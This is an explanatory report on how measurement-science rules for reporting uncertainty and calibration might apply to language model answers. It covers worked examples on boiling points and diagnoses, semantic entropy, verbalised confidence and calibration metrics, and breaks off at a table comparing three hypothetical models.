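# Reporting uncertainty for language model answers the way instruments report measurement error

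## How instruments report error and how language models answer

Since the late 1970s, specialists in metrology, the science of measurement, have developed common rules for reporting how far a result can be trusted. A laboratory that follows them reports a value, a range around it and a probability for that range, and keeps records that link the value to an agreed standard. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also make statements about the world, but mostly without comparable information. Metrologists, statisticians and AI researchers have begun to ask whether the laboratory rules could be adapted to report how reliable a model's answer is.

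### One temperature, fully reported

Take a laboratory that measures the temperature of a water bath. The thermometer shows 20.0 °C. Its calibration certificate, the record of an earlier comparison with a better thermometer, gives a correction of +0.2 °C near this temperature. The laboratory adds the correction and reports:

20.20 °C ± 0.09 °C (k = 2, about 95%)

The measurand, the quantity the laboratory intends to determine, is the temperature of the bath at that place and time. The best estimate is 20.20 °C. The final zero is there only to match the decimal places of the figure after the ± sign, since the display resolves only tenths.

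The rules behind the rest of the line come from a document that metrologists call the GUM, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data — Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2008). JCGM is the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology. Its starting quantity is the standard uncertainty, u, which expresses the spread of values that one could reasonably attribute to the measurand as a standard deviation. Here u is 0.045 °C, a number that the laboratory gets by combining several sources of doubt in an uncertainty budget. Multiplying u by a coverage factor, k, gives the expanded uncertainty:

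U = k · u = 2 × 0.045 °C = 0.09 °C

The result is an interval from 20.11 °C to 20.29 °C. Coverage factors typically lie between 2 and 3. The "about 95%" follows from k = 2 only if the values have a roughly normal (bell-shaped) distribution, in which about 95% of cases lie within two standard deviations of the mean. JCGM warns that the percentage is only as reliable as the assumptions about the distribution.

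Error, unlike uncertainty, is the difference between a measured value and the true value. Suppose a far better thermometer later measures the bath at 20.23 °C. The reported value was then in error by −0.03 °C, and the bare reading by −0.23 °C. The uncertainty is still 0.09 °C, because it described what the laboratory knew at the time. Laboratories usually have no better thermometer to compare against, so they don't know the error and report uncertainty instead. A result with a large uncertainty can still have almost no error by luck. The true value can also fall outside the reported interval, which should happen for about one in twenty 95% intervals.

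The thermometer reads low by about the same amount every time. This is a systematic effect, and the laboratory corrects for it as far as it can. Nobody knows the 0.2 °C correction exactly, so the ±0.09 °C includes the uncertainty in it. Random effects, such as small currents in the bath, push repeated readings up and down. Averaging more readings reduces the influence of random effects, but it doesn't correct the systematic one.

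Agreement on all this is fairly recent. In 1977 the International Committee for Weights and Measures, the highest authority in metrology, recognised that countries had no common way of expressing uncertainty and asked for a recommendation. A questionnaire went to 32 national laboratories. Almost all of the 21 that replied wanted an international procedure, but they disagreed on which one. Laboratories needed a shared method to compare their results. If a second laboratory reports 20.35 °C for the same bath, the gap of 0.15 °C is alarming when both laboratories claim ±0.02 °C and unremarkable when both claim ±0.2 °C. A shared method also lets a laboratory use the uncertainty of one result to calculate the uncertainty of the next, as with the certificate here.

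Seven international organisations prepared the GUM and its companion, the international vocabulary of metrology (VIM), in 1993. In 1997 they set up the joint committee, JCGM, which has maintained both since (JCGM, *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement*, 2023). According to the minutes in JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the working groups could not agree whether to redefine measurement uncertainty as "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". Two thirds of about 450 respondents at a 2025 webinar favoured the change, though half of the respondents also wanted more justification for it. The current draft keeps the older definition, under which uncertainty is a parameter that describes a spread of values. The choice matters for language models because "doubt" applies more easily than "spread" to results that are not numbers.

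### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the draw yields a token that marks the end. For a question x and an answer y made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

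p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A language model's answer is one draw from a distribution over possible answers. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), a study of how models and people express doubt, starts from the same description.

Suppose a user asks a model at what temperature ethanol boils at normal atmospheric pressure, to the nearest degree. The right answer is 78 °C, and the model gives "78" a probability of 0.70, "79" 0.20 and "80" 0.10. If it draws its answer at random from these probabilities, about seven of every ten users who ask will get the right answer and three will get a wrong one. Developers can make the most probable token more likely to be chosen by lowering a setting called "temperature". The program divides the logarithms of the probabilities by this setting before rescaling them. With a setting of 0.5, the three probabilities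 become about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. As the setting approaches zero, the program always takes the most probable token.

Some variation remains even then. A user who words the question differently gives the model a different input. A model that searches the web may retrieve different pages on different days. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and if the program still samples, one early draw can lead to a different conclusion. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, classifies uncertainty by whether it arises in the input, the reasoning, the trained parameters, or the prediction itself.

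The comparison with the thermometer is slightly inexact here. JCGM attributes scatter in repeated readings to influences that the laboratory failed to hold constant, but part of a model's scatter is there by design. A developer can switch that part off without changing whether the most probable answer is correct.

### Where a confidence figure might come from

The most direct source of an uncertainty estimate is the token probabilities, such as the 0.70 in the ethanol example, but many providers do not disclose them. Token probabilities also depend on wording, so the probability of a single answer is split among "78 °C", "about 78 degrees" and "seventy-eight". They can also mislead after long reasoning. If the reasoning ends in "so it must be 79", the model will give "79" a probability near 1 as the final answer, however shaky the earlier steps were.

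Measuring agreement among repeated answers requires no access to the model's internals. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026), which tested models as graders of student work, used this approach for that reason and defined uncertainty as the variability of the grade over N repetitions. If ten answers to the ethanol question split seven, two and one, agreement is 70%. Researchers often use entropy instead, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of each distinct answer. Entropy is zero when all the answers agree and grows as they spread. For this split it is 0.80 (in natural logarithms), compared with 1.10 if the three answers were equally common. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) compared methods and found that two measures of agreement among sampled answers did best overall, although the ranking varied with the type of task and with whether the model reasoned before answering.

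A user can also ask the model how sure it is. The program draws the reply, such as "90%", token by token, like any other text. Training can teach a model to give numbers that match how often its answers are correct, but the process of drawing tokens doesn't guarantee this.

All of these figures lack the comparison with a standard that a thermometer's calibration certificate records. A thermometer that reads 0.2 °C low will show 20.0 °C every time in a steady bath at 20.2 °C. Its readings agree with each other, so only comparison with a better thermometer reveals the error. Similarly, *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) notes that when a model is highly confident of an incorrect fact, its token probabilities and the consistency of its answers may not reveal the mistake. A raw confidence figure is better treated as another reading that someone still has to check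 against known answers.

### Two meanings of "calibration"

Metrologists and machine-learning researchers both call that comparison calibration, and they mean different things by it.

For a metrologist, calibration is an operation on an instrument. JCGM defines it in two steps. The laboratory first establishes, under specified conditions, how the values of measurement standards relate to the instrument's indications, including the uncertainties of both. It then uses that relation to turn a later indication into a result. For the thermometer, the first step was holding it in a bath known to be at 20.2 °C and seeing that it showed 20.0 °C. The second was adding 0.2 °C to a later reading. Calibration in this sense need not change the instrument, because a thermometer that reads low is still usable once its owner knows by how much.

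In machine learning, a set of probabilities is well calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that about 800 of 1,000 answers marked 80% are right. Calibration in this sense does not correct individual answers, nor does it guarantee that the probabilities are informative. A model that is right 60% of the time and marks every answer 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities do not help a user decide which answers to doubt.

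Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) evaluates it alongside calibration. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that gave every right answer 99% and every wrong one 98% would score 1, but its figures would be useless as probabilities. Studies of uncertainty methods commonly report how well a score predicts correctness, as *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* notes, but a good result of that kind does not justify presenting the score as a percentage.

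One procedure fits both senses. Suppose a developer checks a large batch of answers marked 90%, finds that 75% of them are right, and from then on reports 75% wherever the model writes 90%. The stated confidence corresponds to an instrument's indication, and the observed frequency corresponds to the standard. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, call the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy a direct analogue of an instrument's systematic error. That holds if the confidence figure is the reading. If the reading is the medical answer itself, the better analogue is a laboratory that prints ±0.02 °C where it should have printed ±0.09 °C. The laboratory's measured value may be fine, but its stated uncertainty is too small.

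### The model as instrument and as object

A person who asks a model about ethanol uses the model as an instrument. The measurand is a fact about ethanol, and any uncertainty applies to the answer. A company choosing between two models measures the models themselves by giving each a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with reference answers. In this case the benchmark is the instrument, the measurand is the model's accuracy, and the uncertainty applies to the score.

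The uncertainty of a model's test score is different from the uncertainty of a single answer. If a model answers 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly, and the questions are a random sample from a larger set, the standard uncertainty of the score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1000), or about 1.3 percentage points. With k = 2, the tester can report 80% ± 2.5%. A user who applied the ±2.5% to a single answer would be badly misled. If the question resembles those in the test, the answer has about an 80% chance of being correct. A benchmark of 100,000 questions would reduce the ±2.5 points to ±0.25, but the user would still have a one in five chance of getting a wrong answer.

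Most of the literature that joins metrology to AI treats the model as the thing being measured. In *Metrology for AI*, Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) observed that no scientist reports a mass without the precision and resolution of the balance, whereas AI researchers routinely declared one system better than another without asking whether their test set could detect such a small difference. In *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) called for a separate profession of "model metrology" and doubted that general scores predict behaviour in a particular job. They thought no general benchmark was likely to have predicted the failure at Air Canada, which had to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented.

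### Six premises

This report examines the proposal that a model's answer should come with a figure for its reliability and a documented basis for that figure, as the bath temperature does. The proposal works only if six conditions hold.

1. An answer has a definite target. JCGM wrote the GUM mainly for well-defined quantities with an essentially unique value. The boiling point of ethanol at a stated pressure fits. Names and free text, which make up most of what models produce, fit less obviously.

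2. The figures attached to answers can match frequencies. Of many intervals like the laboratory's, about 95% should contain the true temperature, and of many answers marked 80%, about 80% should be right.

3. Someone can list the sources of error and combine them. A laboratory does so through an equation, Y = f(X₁, …, X_N), which ties the measurand to everything that feeds into it, as *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) sets out. *Uncertainty Profiles for LLMs* (2025) tried something similar for models, with separate estimates for the wording of the question, its ambiguity, the limits of the model's knowledge and the randomness of sampling, and conceded that these may not separate completely. The difficulty has practical effects. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) ran 16 uncertainty methods on 5 models and found that they did consistently worse once the doubt came from anything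 besides missing knowledge, such as an ambiguous question. This premise can fail while the one about frequencies holds, since a developer can match frequencies by checking a large batch of past answers without knowing why any of them went wrong.

4. Agreed references exist. The correction of +0.2 °C rests on comparisons that lead back to a temperature scale which all laboratories share. A frequency of right answers rests on reference answers that somebody wrote, and mistakes in those pass into every figure computed from them.

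5. Tested behaviour persists until use. The laboratory assumes that its thermometer has not drifted since calibration. A provider can replace the model overnight, and users can ask questions unlike any in the test.

6. Readers can act on the report. If a process tolerates anything below 20.5 °C, an interval that ends at 20.29 °C settles the matter. What someone should do with an answer marked 80% depends on what a mistake would cost, and on whether the reader understands the figure at all.

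### Who has proposed parts of this template

National measurement institutes have been the most active. At Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Adel, Bilson and colleagues (2024) reviewed the laboratory's research on trustworthy machine learning and emphasized quantifying uncertainty. The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative in which NPL takes part, comes closest to addressing individual answers, because it wants AI systems' predictions and decisions to be accompanied by a reliable quantitative assessment of uncertainty. In November 2026 NPL opened a centre for the measurement of AI. According to NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, its work includes methods for defining what a test measures and for quantifying the uncertainty.

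Other bodies have asked for uncertainty statements about whole systems. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI is Statistics* recommends that regulators adopt a common statistical framework for evaluating AI that requires uncertainty quantification. In the United States, NIST's *New Report* presents statistical models meant to make benchmark results more valid. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that metrology probably won't be enough by itself. It proposes reserving metrological methods for physical quantities, such as those of computing hardware, and using psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits, for much of what models do.

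Zabolotnii and colleagues come closest to applying the whole template. They treat a clinical AI system as an instrument that "measures" the patient's state. Test cases with known answers serve as its calibration standards, repeated testing as recalibration, and a documented trail of evidence behind each output as traceability. They also propose 16 indicators, including the share of responses that stay the same when someone rephrases the input. The scheme is a conceptual framework, with thresholds and trials still to come, so it is evidence that the vocabulary of measurement can be applied to AI systems, but not yet that the practice can.

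Metrologists who have examined their own principles one by one sound more cautious. Delaborde (2024), in *Enhancing Control of Generative AI Through Metrology*, a talk to the directors of national measurement institutes, raised questions about nearly every principle. Researchers have accepted metrics but no units of measurement, and Delaborde asked which reference methods could support traceability and how to calibrate a software test bench. The JCGM group responsible for the GUM held a workshop on AI in November 2025 and, according to the JCGM minutes, identified a need for terminology that both fields recognise.

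*Framing Issues of Measurement in AI* (Mari, 2026) returns to the doubts about the first premise. Mari, who represents the International Electrotechnical Commission on the joint committee, divides AI systems by how hard their quality is to measure. For traditional classifiers, such as spam filters, the measurand is well defined and the measurement problems are solved or at least familiar. Mari calls these problems partially solved and hard for systems that answer single questions, and unsolved and very hard for conversational systems, because different judges may share no criteria for a good answer.

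## What an answer is a measurement of

Reporting a model's answer the way a laboratory reports a temperature assumes that the answer has a definite target. Three requests test this assumption. A chemist asks for the boiling point of ethanol, a doctor describes a patient's rash and asks for the diagnosis, and the patient asks for a paragraph about living with the condition. The model gives the chemist a number, the doctor the name of a condition, and the patient a dozen separate claims. Metrology has well-developed rules only for the number.

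### A number

Ethanol's boiling point is a quantity, so the arithmetic of the GUM applies to it without change. In the earlier example, a model gave 78 °C a probability of 0.70, 79 °C 0.20 and 80 °C 0.10. Answers drawn from this distribution have a mean of 78.4 °C and a standard deviation of about 0.7 °C. If the same probabilities fell on 78, 88 and 98 °C, the standard deviation would be about 7 °C, and a chemist planning a distillation would have good reason to look the figure up. In both cases the standard deviation describes only the scatter among the answers, and the standard uncertainty must also allow for any error that all the answers share.

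The word "measurement" is a stretch even here. The third edition of the VIM defines measurement as a process of "experimentally obtaining" values that one can reasonably attribute to a quantity, as Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025) note in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*. A model that answers the question about ethanol produces a figure from text about ethanol, not from a signal from the substance itself, so the nearest laboratory equivalent is looking the value up in a handbook. The GUM allows a laboratory to use a handbook value in a calculation as long as it attaches an uncertainty to the value. Someone can treat a model's answer the same way without calling it a measurement, but they still have to find out how often the model is wrong.

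### Why a diagnosis is not a measurement

Suppose the model gives atopic eczema a probability of 0.7, psoriasis 0.2 and ringworm 0.1. These are the same probabilities as in the ethanol example, but the three diagnoses have no mean or standard deviation because the distance between two diseases can't be measured.

The VIM calls such a property nominal. Its third edition defines a nominal property as one that has "no magnitude", and gives the colour of a paint sample and a two-letter country code as examples. A note adds that "measurement does not apply to nominal properties". This follows from the definitions, because measurement yields values of quantities and measurement uncertainty describes the dispersion of those values, so a property without magnitude has no measured value and no measurement uncertainty. Determining a nominal property is instead called an "examination". A note on reference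 materials in the same edition says that the result of an examination has an uncertainty, but that this is not a measurement uncertainty.

Bilson and colleagues use the psychologist Stanley Stevens's classification of scales, which sorts values by how they can be compared. Names form a nominal scale, on which two values can only be the same or different. An ordinal scale, such as the stages of cancer, adds an order and therefore a median. Calendar years also have meaningful differences, and masses have a true zero as well. Means and standard deviations require meaningful differences, but the VIM counts even ordinal properties as quantities. A model's reply of "stage II" therefore counts as a measurement and a reply of "eczema" does not, even if both are equally reliable.

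Not all metrologists accept this distinction. Bilson and colleagues report that publications from NIST in the United States and New Zealand's Measurement Standards Laboratory also use "measurement" for names. Antonio Possolo of NIST has argued that laboratories need methods for the uncertainty of names whichever word they use. Mari, Narduzzi and colleagues quote him in *Foundations of uncertainty in evaluation of nominal properties* and add that a laboratory that reports a blood group simply as "A" implies that the result is certain. A chatbot's reply of "eczema" also implies certainty.

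Mari and colleagues, who belong to the working group responsible for the VIM but write in their own name, treat examination uncertainty as a generalisation of measurement uncertainty. In the broadest sense, uncertainty is doubt about which values to report. To calculate with it, one represents the doubt by a probability distribution and summarises the distribution by an index. On this account, names and quantities are treated alike until the last step, which is choosing a particular index, such as the standard deviation. A distribution over diagnoses is as legitimate as one over temperatures, but it needs a different index.

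Mari and colleagues give the example of a program that reads printed letters. The shape "P" is one letter in the Latin alphabet and another in Greek or Cyrillic, so the program's answer can be judged right or wrong only against a stated alphabet. They argue that two examination results are comparable only if they refer to the same classification system, much as two lengths are comparable only if both trace back to the same unit. Names have no equivalent of the International System of Units, and classifications change as knowledge improves. In 2013, for example, the American Psychiatric Association merged Asperger's disorder into autism spectrum disorder. A model trained on texts from before and after the change may produce either name for the same patient. A report on a model's diagnosis should therefore state the classification and its edition before any percentage.

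### The draft fourth edition

The 2026 draft of the fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* adds a chapter of 20 entries on nominal properties. It introduces the examinand, the property that someone intends to examine, as the counterpart of the measurand. Other entries cover examination uncertainty, examination standards, examination calibration and examination traceability. Most of the new entries come from a vocabulary that international federations of clinical chemists and chemists wrote for clinical laboratories. The drafters also reconsidered the definition of measurement but kept it after an inquiry among JCGM's member organisations. A diagnosis would therefore still not be a measurement, but it could have its own calibration and traceability.

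The chapter is much thinner than its counterpart for quantities. The draft has separate entries for the standard uncertainty, expanded uncertainty, coverage interval and uncertainty budget of a measurement, but only one entry on uncertainty for examinations. According to JCGM, the drafters had to wait to settle that entry until they knew the outcome of the dispute over redefining measurement uncertainty as "doubt". When the working groups failed to agree, the drafters used the definition in the clinical vocabulary instead.

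The fourth edition had apparently not come out by early December 2026. In January JCGM decided to put the final draft to a six-month vote of its member organisations, with only editorial changes possible before publication and substantive comments left for a later edition. Voting on the ISO/IEC version opened on 21 April and closed on 14 July. The catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology* (2007) lists this third edition as current and its successor as under development. The working group meets from 7 to 11 December, according to *JCGM-WG2:VIM* (2026), a page of the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), and JCGM next meets on 22 January 2027. For now, the edition in force has a term for what a diagnosing model does but no rules for reporting how uncertain the result is.

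### Probabilities for names

Bilson and colleagues at NPL propose such rules for classifiers, programs that assign each case to one of a fixed list of classes. For a quantity, the full statement of uncertainty is a probability density, a curve over all the possible values. For a name, they replace the curve with a probability for each of the K classes, p₁ to p_K, which add up to 1. The classifier's answer is the most probable class, and they call its probability, p̂, the confidence. The doctor's model could also report "eczema or psoriasis" with a probability of 0.9, a prediction set that roughly corresponds to a coverage interval.

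A laboratory condenses a density into a standard deviation. The counterpart for names is a summary statistic with these properties:

1. It is never negative.
2. It is zero if, and only if, one class has a probability of 1.
3. It is largest when all the classes are equally probable.

Dividing by the largest possible value puts the statistic on a scale from 0 to 1. (Readers of the preprint should beware of a summary sentence that has this backwards, with zero for equal probabilities. The published version corrects it.)

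Several statistics meet these conditions. Wilcox's variation ratio uses only the top probability:

u = 1 − (K · p̂ − 1) / (K − 1)

Normalised entropy uses all of them:

H = −Σ pₖ log_K pₖ

The index of qualitative variation, common in the social sciences, is based on the chance that two independent draws from the distribution would differ. Here are the results for two patients, with the probabilities in the order eczema, psoriasis, ringworm:

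| Statistic | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Variation ratio | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Index of qualitative variation | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The variation ratio for both patients is 1 − (3 × 0.7 − 1)/2 = 0.45. Their entropies differ because the first patient has three diagnoses still possible and the second has two. Metrologists have not agreed on which statistic to use. The choice matters because a reader who sees "0.45" in one report and "0.73" in another cannot tell that both describe the same patient.

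The doctor cannot tell from any of these numbers which alternatives remain. Steroid creams help with eczema and psoriasis but can make ringworm worse, so a probability of 0.3 for ringworm calls for a test before treatment. Swapping the probabilities of psoriasis and ringworm would leave every statistic in the table unchanged, because the classes are treated as labels with no relation to each other. Bilson and colleagues define a distance between classes, but it is 0 if they are the same and 1 otherwise, so every wrong diagnosis is equally far from the right one.

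The statistics also depend on the length of the list. Deleting ringworm, which had a probability of zero for the second patient, raises the variation ratio from 0.45 to 0.60 and the normalised entropy from 0.56 to 0.88, although nothing about the patient has changed. Bilson and colleagues recommend passing on all the class probabilities when a classifier's output is used in another calculation, because one generally cannot recover them from a single statistic. The same advice seems right for human readers when the list is as short as this one.

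The probabilities themselves have to reflect everything that could make the classification wrong. Bilson and colleagues name five sources of uncertainty, which apply to the doctor's question as follows:

- **Training data.** Some of the cases from which the model learned had wrong or imprecise descriptions, or the wrong diagnosis.
- **Class assignment.** The description may fit more than one disease, however good the model is.
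- **Choice of model.** Another type of model might have given another answer.
- **Model parameters.** Training on limited data leaves the model's internal values uncertain.
- **New input.** The doctor may have described this rash inaccurately.

An uncertainty budget is used to combine them. A case study by Bilson and colleagues shows how far the result can be from the truth even when the method represents four of the five. They classified satellite pixels from a 20 km square in Scotland as forest, cropland, grassland or settlement, training on a tenth of the pixels from 2020. The classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 1.2% of the remaining 2020 pixels and 5.7% of the 2021 pixels. The uncertainty statistics rose too, as they should. But the averages they report imply that the classifier's own probabilities predicted error rates of only about 0.6% and 2.3%. The report had a sound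 form but understated the uncertainty by a factor of two or more.

The framework applies to a language model that must choose from a fixed list, as when a hospital restricts answers to a set of diagnostic codes, but most users don't give the model a list.

### Answers without a list of classes

If the doctor simply asks what the rash is, the model may write "atopic eczema" one time and "atopic dermatitis" the next. These are names for the same disease, but a program that compares the words will count them as a disagreement. K is also undefined, because nobody has fixed the set of possible answers.

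Kuhn and colleagues proposed a way round this in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in 2024 as a detector of hallucinations, fluent statements with no basis in fact. They called the measure semantic entropy. It works as follows:

1. A program puts the same question to the model several times, with random sampling switched on. Say that ten replies come back: "atopic eczema" three times, "atopic dermatitis" twice, "most likely atopic eczema" twice, "psoriasis" twice and "ringworm" once.
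2. A second model compares the replies in pairs. If each implies the other in the context of the question, they go into the same group. The seven replies that mean atopic eczema form one group.
3. The program gives each group a probability. In the simplest version this is its share of the replies, here 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.
4. It calculates the entropy of the groups.

The entropy would be 1.56 nats over the five different wordings, but it is 0.80 nats over the three groups, so about half of the apparent uncertainty came from differences in wording.

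Two replies are grouped together only if each implies the other. "Atopic dermatitis" implies "dermatitis", but not the reverse, so the vaguer reply gets its own group and raises the entropy, even though a doctor would see no conflict. A small sample can also miss an alternative. A diagnosis with a probability of 10% has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of never appearing in ten replies. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect errors that vary from one reply to the next. If the model has learned a mistake and repeats it every time, semantic entropy is zero. Even so, the comparison in *The Origins of Stochasticity* showed that agreement among sampled answers has remained useful.

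In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Dixon (2026) has the evaluator declare, before the model answers, a finite set of states that matter for the decision and a map that assigns wordings to them. For example, when a model assesses a patient, "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" both belong to the urgent state. The model gives these phrases probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 with one prompt, and 0.20 and 0.40 with another that contains the same information. The most probable phrase changes, but the total for urgent wording is 0.60 both times. Wordings that match none of the states stay in the calculation as a remainder, which shows how much of the model's output the map fails to cover.

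The 0.60 is still only the probability of urgent wording. To turn it into a probability that the patient needs urgent care, Dixon adds a calibration step, which compares the grouped probabilities with reference probabilities on some cases and then tests the relation on others. This resembles a laboratory's two-step calibration of a thermometer. In the example, 0.60 might correspond to a 0.51 probability that the patient needs urgent care.

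Dixon tested the method with two language models, on market reports compiled from Federal Reserve data and on simulations in which the exact probabilities were known. The calibrated estimates outperformed the percentages the same models gave when asked. Rephrasing the prompt changed the estimates little, but the order of the evidence in the prompt still mattered. The exact test of the estimates comes from simulations, since in medicine nobody knows the true probability that a given patient is urgent. The method also requires the probabilities of whole phrases, which many providers do not disclose. Its main contribution to the first premise is that the states are declared in advance. A doctor who declares that only "urgent" and "not urgent" matter has defined an examinand, and the model's free text becomes evidence about it. The map cannot be used where nobody can list the states in advance,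 as with an open request for advice.

### A paragraph with many claims

The patient's paragraph on living with eczema might cover causes, triggers, creams, bathing and when to see a doctor. Comparing whole paragraphs by meaning quickly becomes unreliable. If ten sampled paragraphs agree on eleven of twelve claims and each differs from the others on the twelfth, the rule of mutual implication puts them in ten separate groups. The entropy is then the maximum for ten samples, even though the patient would learn almost the same things from any of them.

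For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues used a model to split the text into single factual claims and write questions that each claim would answer. The model then answers those questions afresh several times, and the program calculates the semantic entropy of the new answers together with the original claim. Each claim thus gets its own target. In Stevens's terms, "true" and "false" are the two classes of a nominal property, so the framework for names applies.

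A collection of claims has no single reliability. Suppose a paragraph makes twelve claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. If their errors are independent, the chance that all twelve are true is 0.95¹², or 54%. If the claims are either all true or all false, because they all come from the same source, the chance is 95%. A label reading "95% reliable" could describe either case. A useful report would state whether the figure applies to each claim or to the whole paragraph, and a figure for the whole would need evidence about how errors cluster.

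Omissions are even harder to assess. A paragraph on steroid creams may contain only true statements and still leave out the warning that matters most to the patient. Scoring its claims cannot reveal the omission. Someone would first have to define what a complete answer contains, because the request did not.

### Questions that leave the target open

The chemist's question was unusually precise because it named the substance and the pressure, and asked for the nearest degree. Suppose a user instead asks what temperature alcohol boils at. At normal atmospheric pressure the answer is 78 °C for ethanol, 65 °C for methanol and 82 °C for isopropyl alcohol, a common disinfectant. In Denver, where the air pressure is lower, ethanol boils at about 73 °C.

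Metrologists use "definitional uncertainty" for the part of measurement uncertainty that arises because the definition of the measurand contains only so much detail. A better instrument cannot reduce it, so laboratories add detail to the definition until the remaining uncertainty is too small to matter. Chemists, for instance, use both 101.325 kPa and 100 kPa as a standard pressure, and the choice shifts ethanol's boiling point by about 0.3 °C. Someone who needs the boiling point to a tenth of a degree has to specify the pressure, but the nearest degree doesn't require it. The draft fourth edition of the VIM lists definitional uncertainty among the terms for measurement, but its chapter on names has no counterpart, and model answers would need one most there.

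Methods based on the spread of answers do not distinguish this doubt from ignorance. Suppose a model has the right figure for all three alcohols and answers the vague question with 78 °C in 70% of cases, 65 °C in 20% and 82 °C in 10%. The normalised entropy is 0.73, the same as for the model whose answers for ethanol varied between 78, 79 and 80 °C. A better source would help the ethanol model, but this one needs the user to specify the alcohol. Averaging its answers makes matters worse, because the mean is 75.8 °C, at which none of the three liquids boils under normal pressure.

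The opposite failure is more dangerous. A model that always takes "alcohol" to mean ethanol replies "78 °C" every time. The entropy of its answers is zero, so a user with a bottle of isopropyl alcohol gets the wrong boiling point with no sign of doubt. Both failures fit the finding in *Why Don't You Know?* that uncertainty methods do worse when a question is ambiguous than when the model lacks knowledge. A method that does well on a benchmark of clear questions may therefore do much worse on the questions people actually type.

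Ambiguity also differs from the class assignment uncertainty in the doctor's case, where the question is clear but the description of the rash may not contain enough information to answer it. A photograph or a skin test could help there. Sometimes both problems occur together. A patient can have eczema and ringworm at once, so a separate probability for each disease would be better than a list of probabilities that add up to 1, which is appropriate only when exactly one diagnosis is correct.

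The remedy in metrology is to include the definition of the measured quantity in the result. A model, or the software around it, could ask which alcohol the user means, or print its interpretation with the answer, as in "ethanol at 101.325 kPa: 78 °C, 90%". The 90% then applies only to ethanol's boiling point at that pressure, and doesn't include the chance that the user meant something else.

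## Confidence stated by the model

The easiest way to get a probability for an answer is to ask the model for one. The user, or the software around the model, adds the request to the question, and the model writes its confidence next to its answer, as in "ethanol at 101.325 kPa: 78 °C, 90%". The research literature calls this stated confidence "verbalised confidence". The method takes a single reply and no access to token probabilities, so it works with any chatbot.

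### Asking for a figure

The wording of the request determines what a model's stated confidence refers to. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models four-option multiple-choice questions and asked for an answer and a whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt defined 100 as complete certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked for a probability for every option and rescaled the numbers when they did not add up to 1. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) sometimes asked a model to rate its chance of solving a problem instead of solving it. That forecast can differ from the model's confidence in a finished answer.

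Instructions can also raise or lower the confidence a model states. Miao and Ungar added 11 notes, ranging from cautious to confident, to the same request and obtained figures below 25% and above 75% for the same question. The figures are coarse, too. In one test by Michael and colleagues, ordinary chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of cases, while models that reason at length before answering did so in 61%.

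Testers must also decide what to do with unusable replies. ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted a refusal as a random guess at 25%, because leaving refusals out would make models that decline the hardest questions look better. Michael and colleagues kept only questions for which every model gave a usable reply. This left 86 of the 230 logic questions in one set from a law school admission test, and the dropped questions may well have been harder than those kept.

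### Scoring the figures

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability, p, and the outcome, y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

B = (1/N) · Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

An answer marked 90% adds 0.01 to the sum if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. The expected score is lowest when the stated confidence equals the answer's actual chance of being right. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, and stating 100% gives 0.30.

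The expected calibration error (ECE) measures probability calibration alone. A tester sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, acc_b the share of them that are right, and conf_b their average stated confidence.

Suppose three models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. Model A assigns 60% confidence to every answer. Model B assigns 90% to 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 15% to the other 40, of which 6 are right. Model C divides the answers into the same two groups as B but assigns them 99% and 80%.

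| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| B | 90% or 15% | 0 | 0.105 | 0.88 |
| C | 99% or 80% | 31 points | 0.279 | 0.88 |

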